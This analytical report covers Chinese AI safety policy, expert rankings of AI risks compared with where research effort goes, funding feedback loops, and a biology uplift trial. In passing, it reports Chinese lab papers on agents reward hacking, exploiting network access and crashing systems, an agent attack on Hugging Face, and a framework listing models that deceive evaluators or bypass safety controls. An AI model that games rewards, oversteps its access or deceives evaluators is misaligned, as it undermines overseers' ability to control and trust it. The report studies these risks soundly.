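Content control is the best-established part of the state's approach. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes a July 2026 study that found political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI, which treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a "content security" risk. When HRIC asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen killings, the model avoided the question.

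No Western risk category quite fits this work. Misinformation comes closest, but under the Chinese standards an accurate statement can also be a risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Guo and Zhang found a link between *anquan* and "stability" in official texts, which fits this account.

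Chinese officials also work on harms that Western critics would recognise. AI Safety in China reports that new rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Chen (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

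TC260, one of China's main AI standards bodies, set up a working group on AI safety. The group's 2026 priorities include agents, guardrails and data security. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards.

Chinese AI safety research took up severe risks later and more unevenly. Most of the entries below come from Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, including its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The last comes from a 2026 Indian Express news report, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

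| Date | Who | Position on severe risks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Head of a state-affiliated think tank | Warned of CBRN misuse | AI Safety in China |
| Late 2025 | A standards body, in guidelines on AI emergencies | Mentioned frontier risks only briefly | AI Safety in China |
| Late 2025 | The government, in a white paper on arms control | Flagged AI's use with dual-use chemicals, but no other CBRN or cyber misuse | AI Safety in China |
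| Late 2025 | A state-affiliated think tank | Ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority | AI Safety in China |
| February 2026 | CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry | Extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks | AI Safety in China |
| September 2026 | The AI regulator | Flagged loss of control and biological risks | AI Safety in China |
| September 2026 | TC260, in its governance framework | Listed models that deceive evaluators, conceal capabilities or bypass safety controls | The Indian Express |

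The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority was probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which published a report on AI safety and security in November 2025. The think tank considered loss of control related to artificial general intelligence unlikely in the near term. Few institutions anywhere have written down both a priority and the risk estimate behind it. Because this one did, critics can dispute the estimate without accusing the think tank of biased framing. Extending the benchmark a few months later does not necessarily contradict the ranking, because a medium-to-low priority risk may still deserve a test.

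CAICT runs the nearest Chinese equivalent to a public testing programme. Companies register for its 2026 assessments in five categories and receive certificates, and CAICT publishes the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that CAICT's earlier tests found hallucination rates above 10% in all 15 models examined. Hallucination is mainly a reliability problem, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have published little testing of it. A certificate gives companies a reason to pass a known test, but probably not to look for dangers that the test leaves out.

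### Safety as compliance

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents observations from people who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin reports that the leading Chinese companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. Regulators concentrated on information security and content, and CBRN misuse received little attention. Loss of control was largely absent from company priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. These are impressions from conversations, many of them with people who wanted something from Washington, but other evidence supports them.

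The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found a published, model-specific safety result for only 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those 31 had a result available by launch. The firm counted tests for toxicity, privacy and jailbreaks as well as dangerous capabilities, so the low figure isn't due to a narrow definition of safety.

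The period includes years before system cards became common in the West, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. Private tests would not be counted either. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It pointed out that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess what a model can do. This is roughly the pattern to expect if companies do only what the rules require.

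Voluntary commitments have added little. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that a 2025 version of commitments first organised by CAICT put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The exception in China is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that worked with Concordia AI on a risk strategy and published its own tests for frontier risks.

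Some companies disclose problems in technical papers that they don't call safety research. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, found papers from Chinese laboratories that describe reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. Some agents exploited network access that their restricted environments already allowed, and some crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outside party. Such incidents may not have happened, but the papers can't confirm this because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public.

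### What the comparison can show

Researchers in China and the West can read the same published evidence, so something else must explain a lasting difference in what they study. The growth in Chinese papers can help test two of the proposed causes of the growth in Western research, donors and the debate about extinction.

Foreign donors had little direct access to China. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino explains that foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. He writes that independent safety research in China has "basically no money", a judgement he bases on his time in Beijing and on interviews. EconoTimes notes that no available figures show how much independent groups receive. Chinese charities also received far less than American ones in 2023, about $21 billion for all causes compared with $557 billion.

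Chinese frontier safety papers still grew by roughly 80% a year from early 2024 to April 2026. The narrow conference count grew by about 120% between 2024 and 2025. The two rates are close enough to suggest that safety research did not need a Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving to grow quickly, and that a cause common to China and the West, such as the arrival of capable chat models, produced much of the growth. The comparison is weakened by the many Chinese papers that also appear in the conference count, and by Concordia AI's figures being numbers of papers rather than shares of all Chinese AI research. If Chinese AI research as a whole was growing nearly as fast, safety's share may hardly have changed.

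Donors may have affected who works on AI safety more than how many papers are published. Corvino thinks a young American researcher can spend years at a small non-profit on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company considers important, while the main Chinese institutions are state-backed and more hierarchical. Shanghai AI Lab alone co-authored about one in ten of the papers Concordia AI counted. Its head, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so one appointment can influence both research and standards.

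Differences in topic are harder to interpret than the test first suggests, because two governments can rationally reach different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose an experiment's result is three times as likely if loss of control is a serious risk as if it is not. A government that initially saw a 10% chance that the risk was serious should move to 25%, and one that started at 2% should move to about 6%. Both would have updated correctly, but the first would still consider a serious risk about four times as likely as the second would. The think tank's late-2025 ranking could reflect a similarly low starting estimate.

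Agreement between governments should therefore be more informative. In the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chinese regulators warned about loss of control, which was also the subject of the October guidance in the United States and the British institute's letter to Burnham. The three governments used different names for the subject (*anquan*, "super intelligence" and "security") and had different political reasons to avoid it. Shared evidence is the simplest explanation for why they all turned to the same risk within about five months.

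However, Chinese interest was already growing before the attack. CAICT extended its benchmark in February, and in May Concordia AI reported that, in its own tests, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. On 17 July President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his speech to the Shanghai conference, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Two days later a forum there held sessions on agents' loss of control and emergency management (Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026)). The organisers must have planned at least some of this before anyone had investigated the attack.

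Diplomacy is a competing explanation. The September framework appeared shortly before Xi met Trump, with AI on the agenda. China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the association mainly represents the country in international discussions and, in mid-2025, did not appear to have the structure to test models itself. Chinese documents that foreigners read may therefore emphasise loss of control more than domestic regulation does. The framework supports this interpretation, because it names the risks but imposes no duties tied to a model's capabilities.

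The same people also advise on both sides. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement of research priorities, included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI. Agreement within such a group results partly from its meetings.

China and the United States differ most clearly in how they frame who should act. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from the consultancy Trivium China, Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes the risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. When Dario Amodei called on companies to slow frontier AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper *China Daily* called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Washington also rejected it. Both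 governments accepted some of the evidence about dangerous models but rejected the conclusion that would have required them to give up the most.

Four other differences between the countries would distort even a count that used one definition:

- Language: English-language conferences miss work that appears only in Chinese, which probably includes much of the research on content and data security.
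- Venue: preprints, conferences and company reports contain different subjects. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a report on an index of AI research, also says that mainland Chinese research is the most concentrated on fashionable topics, while American research covers a wider range. A large Chinese share of alignment papers may therefore reflect a general habit of following popular subjects.
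- Censorship: Chinese researchers and companies have reason not to publish results that embarrass the authorities. The company Z.ai removed its public list of the software vulnerabilities its model had found and now reports new ones through state databases, according to Colville. Political pressure affects American research as well, as the cancelled misinformation grants showed, but there the researchers could complain publicly.
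- Computing: several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less capacity for testing. They had an interest in saying so, since they wanted the restrictions lifted. Even so, the claim is plausible for the most expensive tests, such as long cyberattack exercises, and much less so for simple checks on bias or harmful answers. SemiAnalysis counted those cheaper checks too, and found them missing for most models.

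## Expert rankings of AI risks against where effort went

Countries with access to the same evidence have focused on different AI risks, but that doesn't show which country chose well. Critics who think the money or research has gone to the wrong risks usually cite what experts consider most serious. Several surveys now rank AI risks or research needs, but how bad a risk is and where more research would help are different questions.

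### How bad experts think the risks are

The broadest ranking of severity comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its 272 experts rated the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that groups about 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The experts answered the same questions in three rounds from September to November 2025 and saw the panel's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, a process called the Delphi method.

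For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was in the next five years. The severity score is the average level, weighted by the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who puts 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on the five levels, for a score of 2.55. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

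The table shows the five highest-scoring risks. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities of the AI itself, such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
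|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five risks have nearly the same severity scores, with only 0.05 of a point between first and fifth. Their chances of catastrophe differ more and put them in a different order. Misalignment is not among the five, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under current practices, well above false information. Ranking by average severity favours risks that will almost certainly do moderate harm, whereas ranking by the chance of catastrophe favours unlikely disasters. Much of the disagreement between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction is about which measure to use.

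The experts' estimates are probably too high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The study warns against this calculation because the risks are likely to be correlated, and adds that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

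The study also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). This order depends partly on how the repository divides the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and if at least 5% of the panel chose the second but not the first, a category combining them would have come first.

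None of these questions was about research. Practical safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points. This may be because the problem is tractable or because risks that start high have more room to fall, and the study could not separate these explanations.

### Where experts think more research would help

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. To measure importance, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. To measure tractability, they used the same scale to rate how much they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant,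 measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with CBRN weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
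| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

Respondents rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, slightly more important than CBRN tests. They rated it far less promising because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such problems need larger, multi-year programmes. A foundation with a small budget could therefore use this survey to justify ignoring access control, and a government could use it to justify a major investment.

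The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of their 15 "most promising" areas averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The broad pattern is more believable, with evaluation and monitoring near the top and the traditional theory of machine learning near the bottom. The survey left out governance and sociotechnical research, so it can't show whether that work would have ranked higher.

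The survey's title is a small example of relabelling. The ICML conference lists *Expert Survey* as a study of "AI Safety & Security" priorities, while the version published in May 2025 uses "Reliability & Security". Both describe the same 53 experts and 105 areas.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reports separate rankings of priorities by importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular is a security company that stands to gain from more spending on AI security. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices, while the most important tended to need government action or deep technical research.

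*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries but contains no ranking. It lists urgent research within policy areas such as cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, mental health and loss of control. For child safety, it describes the science as "comparatively mature". The main obstacles there are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can remove from models. More research on a severe risk is therefore not always a good use of money.

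### What the measures of effort show

The clearest gap between concern and research is in the harms that chatbots may do to their users' minds. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on cognitive and mental health. They found ten, two about addiction and none about deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI. The most studied subjects included factual errors, misinformation, discrimination and hate speech, followed by malicious use and then harmful content. Technical documents from seven families of AI models similarly neglected cognitive and mental health.

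Ten papers is about 0.5% of the roughly 2,000 safety papers in the same count. An equal split among the repository's 24 risks would have given each about 80. Whether this is a mismatch depends on the ranking used. The nearest category in the Delphi study, overreliance and unsafe use, came eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Twentieth place still doesn't obviously justify so little work, because the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical safeguards. Dangerous capabilities, at 12%, is therefore at most 2.4 times as likely as overreliance to cause one.

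The search probably missed some research, because a psychologist studying dependence on chatbots would normally publish outside technical AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves cite research on cognitive decline and addiction to make their case. That research can establish the harm, but it still takes technical work to change how chatbots behave, for example by having them encourage users to disengage.

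Officials' attention follows a different pattern. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded the risks in reports by AI committees in 18 American states and compared them with those in the frameworks in the March 2025 version of the MIT repository. They treat the frameworks as a record of research in human–computer interaction and related fields. The percentages are the shares of documents that mention each risk.

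| Risk | Research frameworks | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 50% |
| Lower job quality and more inequality | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The study's text gives 13% for weapons and cyberattacks in the state reports, but its table gives 16%. The table is probably right, because three of the 18 reports would be 16.7% and no whole number of reports would be 13%.

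State committees gave more attention than the frameworks did to unequal treatment and opaque decisions, and none mentioned misalignment. This may be partly because states run public services and can act on biased software in them. Timing may also matter, because all the reports predate the incidents of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Migineishvili and colleagues used frameworks meant to list risks, while some committee reports were only five pages long. The frameworks also show which risks scholars thought worth listing, not how much they researched them.

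### A rank correlation, step by step

Ren and colleagues used the Spearman correlation to compare safety benchmarks with general ability. It can also compare experts' rankings with measures of effort. Here it runs from −1 to 1 instead of −100% to 100%. This example ranks the five risks with the highest severity scores by the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe under current practices. It compares that ranking with two rough measures of attention, the share of research frameworks and the share of state reports that mention each risk. Ranks are in brackets.

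| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Research frameworks | State reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (1) | 25% (4) | 11% (4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (2) | 57% (1) | 16% (2.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (3) | 41% (2) | 16% (2.5) |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (4) | 19% (5) | 5% (5) |
| False information | 12.8% (5) | 37% (3) | 44% (1) |

1. Subtract each risk's rank in the frameworks from its rank among the experts. The differences are −3, 1, 1, −1 and 2.
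2. Square the differences and add them up: 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 16.
3. Apply Spearman's formula, in which d is a difference in rank and n is the number of risks: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)). This gives 1 − 96 ÷ 120 = 0.2, a weak agreement.

When the state reports are the measure, the squared rank differences add up to 26.5 and ρ is about −0.3. Both calculations use the same expert rankings, which agree slightly with the frameworks but mostly disagree with the state committees.

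Changing the categories has an even larger effect. The Delphi study notes that dangerous capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon could go under either heading. Merging these two categories leaves four risks. The merged risk ranks first for the experts. It also ranks first for the frameworks, because at least 57% of them mention it. Centralisation of power ranks second in both lists, and the other two risks are in opposite orders. The squared rank differences now add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. For the state reports, ρ is still negative, at about −0.2.

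From the same data, a critic could therefore report a correlation of 0.2 as evidence of neglect, and a defender could report 0.8 as evidence of good priorities. Neither figure is reliable, because with four categories, one in six random orderings gives 0.8 or more. The example also covers only the risks that experts ranked highest, so it can't show whether the risks they ranked lowest get less attention. The study's data are public, so an analyst could repeat the calculation with all 24 risks.

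### Whether a mismatch means misallocation

Even a reliable correlation would be a poor test of whether money is in the right place, because the most important risk may already have so much funding that new money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the benefit of spending on a risk grows with the square root of the money, so each extra pound does less good than the last. Risk A is 2.5 times as important as risk B, and A gets £25 million while B gets £1 million. The rankings by importance and spending match, so ρ is 1. But the next pound would do twice as much good if it went to B, because 2.5 ÷ √25 is 0.5 and 1 ÷ √1 is 1. The best split of the £26 million would be about £22.4 million for A and £3.6 million for B.

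A severe risk may also receive little AI research because the remedy lies elsewhere. Centralisation of power ranked second among the Delphi panel's concerns, but the study assigns the structural problems behind it to competition policy, labour protections and governance rather than to developers' safety teams. A count of conference papers or model tests would miss most of that work. Environmental harm is similar. It was given a 12% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards, and developers reported less and less about it between 2022 and 2025. That is a failure of disclosure, but energy regulators probably have more power over the harm than AI researchers do.

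Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest reasons for the neglect of cognitive harms that have little to do with what would help people. Companies deal first with risks that regulators already cover and with faults that make customers distrust a product, and academics follow the companies' lead. If these are the main reasons, a good match between effort and severity would be partly luck. Their other two reasons are that some threats are easier to identify and that researchers prefer "low-hanging fruit". These are close to what O'Brien and colleagues call tractability, which counts in a research area's favour. But a count of papers doesn't show whether researchers chose a problem because it was solvable, which is sensible, or because it would quickly produce a publication, which is not.

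The experts may also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written the papers used to define the research areas, then asked them to rate areas they knew. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities, five named a lack of funding for talented staff as the main bottleneck. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents rated their own work more highly. The low scores for machine-learning theory are some evidence that experts did not always favour their own fields, since its raters presumably knew the subject.

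The Delphi study has a milder version of this problem. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its panel represented a wider range of interests, including risk staff from banks and other large companies, members of the British and Korean AI institutes, and academics. But experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff of companies and non-profits that do safety research, as well as Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors. State committees also heard from interested parties. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

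Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who understand the subjects. It would be better to also ask each expert to rate areas outside their own field, and to publish the difference. This matters because the rankings can influence spending. IAPS, the think tank behind the survey of 105 areas, cited the survey when advising on the US government's plan for AI research.

A sound test for misallocation would need several things that no current study combines:

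- The same categories for risks and effort, with results for at least one other reasonable grouping.
- Effort from every field that deals with the risk, including psychology, policing and competition policy.
- An estimate of what the next sum of money would achieve, for both small and large budgets, rather than the total already spent.
- Ratings from people inside and outside each field.
- A ranking that predates the spending it judges.

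The last condition rules out most comparisons with the paper counts. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, when most of the papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted for 2022–2025 were already out, so its ranking is better suited to judging money that funders allocated in 2026 and later. A ranking can also go out of date quickly. A survey of national security professionals closed on 15 July 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's director for AI security policy notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that this was just before the Hugging Face incident.

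## Whether funded risk categories produce the evidence that keeps them funded

Experts who rank risks rely on findings from tests that someone funded. Critics suspect that this creates a loop in which funding for tests of a risk produces findings, the findings make the risk more prominent, and its prominence brings in more funding. Silva and Oduro describe part of this loop in AI safety, arguing that companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations researchers build, and that those evaluations then shape which research can win funding and publication.

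Even if everyone acts in good faith, a funder who follows the evidence can go wrong when most of it comes from risk categories that funders have already supported.

### A model with two equal risks

Suppose risks A and B are equally common, and one test in five finds a problem with either. A funder who pays for 60 tests of A and 40 of B will learn of 12 problems with A and 8 with B, a 60/40 split that comes only from how the tests were divided. The table shows how the split of effort develops under three rules.

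| Next year's effort is proportional to | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| The square of findings | 60/40 | 69/31 | 84/16 | 96/4 |
| Findings per test | 60/40 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |

Under the squared rule, A's weight in the second year is 12², or 144, and B's is 8², or 64, so A gets 144 ÷ 208, or 69%. The rule represents a funder who overreacts to the leading risk, perhaps because ministers and journalists focus on whatever tops a list. If a funder instead underreacted, with effort following the square root of findings, the split would narrow to 55/45 after a year. No one seems to have measured which rule real funders follow.

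Research on policing has modelled such loops mathematically. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends officers to the areas where past records show the most crime. In their model, an urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day the model draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour.

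When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run mix of colours depends on the starting mix and on luck, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Those estimates would have justified sending 56.7% of officers to one of two areas, but the model ended up sending all of them there.

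Their urn has no squared rule, so a proportional response is enough to skew effort heavily when two risks differ slightly. This happens slowly. With rates of 10% and 11%, the yearly model in the table would take about 23 years to move from an even split to 90/10. The squared rule skews effort much faster and can favour the less common risk. If A starts with 60% of the effort but B is more common, at 11% against 10%, the squared rule still gives A 65% in the second year and 87% in the fourth.

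Residents also report crimes to police, regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but do not end it. Some AI risks generate more such reports than others. Companies notice when hackers break in, and families have sued over chatbots and teenagers. A novice who fails to make a virus with a chatbot's help is unlikely to tell anyone, so evidence about biological misuse comes almost entirely from tests that someone chose to fund. Discrimination can also go unreported, because people turned down for a loan may never learn that software was responsible.

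### Comparing findings per unit of effort

The remedy is to give each finding less weight the more effort went into looking for it. In the policing version, if officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. A funder can make a similar correction by dividing the number of findings by the number of tests. In the example, 12 findings from 60 tests and 8 from 40 both give a rate of 20%, so the funder has no reason to prefer A.

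This is harder with AI risks. A laboratory trial and a set of exam questions are both "tests", but one can cost several times as much as the other, so money or staff time would be a better unit. The rate of findings also doesn't measure severity, which the funder must judge separately. The first tests of a risk probably catch the problems that are easiest to find, so a heavily tested risk may show a low rate even when plenty of danger remains. A risk that nobody tests has no rate, so the remedy only works if every category gets some testing.

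### Biology from grant to grant

Biology is the easiest category to trace, because a few organisations appear at almost every step. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on preventing catastrophic outbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The main steps were these:

- Late 2023: the four companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which has had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The donors included the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn.
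- November 2024: Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024).
- March 2025: the same funder recommended $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025)). It also recommended $18,550 for a public dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests (Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025)).
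- April 2025: SecureBio published the virology test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The AI Safety Fund had supported it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.
- June 2025: the Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, were paying for a laboratory trial to see whether AI helps novices.
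- December 2025: the AI Safety Fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects. One was SecureBio's, on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

SecureBio's findings also attracted publicity. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead the organisation and its AI team, report in *SecureBio AI* that all the leading American developers cited its tests in 2025. Speakers at a congressional hearing on AI and biology referred to the virology test throughout, and *Time* magazine covered it. In the same year SecureBio received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), several grants from the Forum, a contract with the American government's AI centre and part of a European Union contract. Its AI team tripled. Donoughe and a colleague were also among several dozen informal reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and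 colleagues.

Mueller and Donoughe don't claim that the publicity brought the money, and the dates suggest that much of the money came first. The $4 million grant predates the virology results by five months. The multi-year grant they mention may be the same one, since Open Philanthropy awarded the $4 million only weeks before 2025 began. The AI Safety Fund had also chosen biosecurity as a category before SecureBio published the test. The call for proposals for its second round, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The results may still have helped SecureBio win one of the 11 places.

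The pattern fits a weaker version of the loop, in which funders pick a category early and the findings make it easier to keep funding it. Commercial ties may matter as much as publicity. SecureBio now licenses its tests to several AI companies, so some of its income depends on those companies continuing to test for biological risk.

Cybersecurity differs in that much of its evidence comes from outside funded tests. In October 2026 the British government announced £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find software vulnerabilities (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). The UK institute's test results had shown rapid gains by then. But that week companies and governments had also rushed to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).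 The government must have planned the package before the flaws came to light, but they still show that cyber risks can attract attention without a funded test.

### A funded trial that found no significant effect

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that funded tests do not always produce alarming findings. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

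The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Through the Forum, AI companies partly funded a test of whether their own products were dangerous, and a null result suited them. Staff from six technology companies helped with the design or operations. The outcome was harder to steer because Hong and colleagues registered the study in advance, assessors did not know which group a sample came from, and the funders had no authority over the design.

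The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model built after the fact. It estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI models more than roughly tripled a novice's success on such tasks. The statistical model put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, but this doesn't establish that AI helped, because the interval includes a reduction of about a quarter.

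The 1.42 ratio also doesn't estimate how much easier it became to make a virus from start to finish, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from tasks where the AI group did better, especially cell culture, which 69% of that group completed compared with 55% of the other. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Readers could accurately quote these mixed results to support either alarm or reassurance.

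### Whether attention to biology fell

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts before the wet lab results came out. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, five times the actual figure. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

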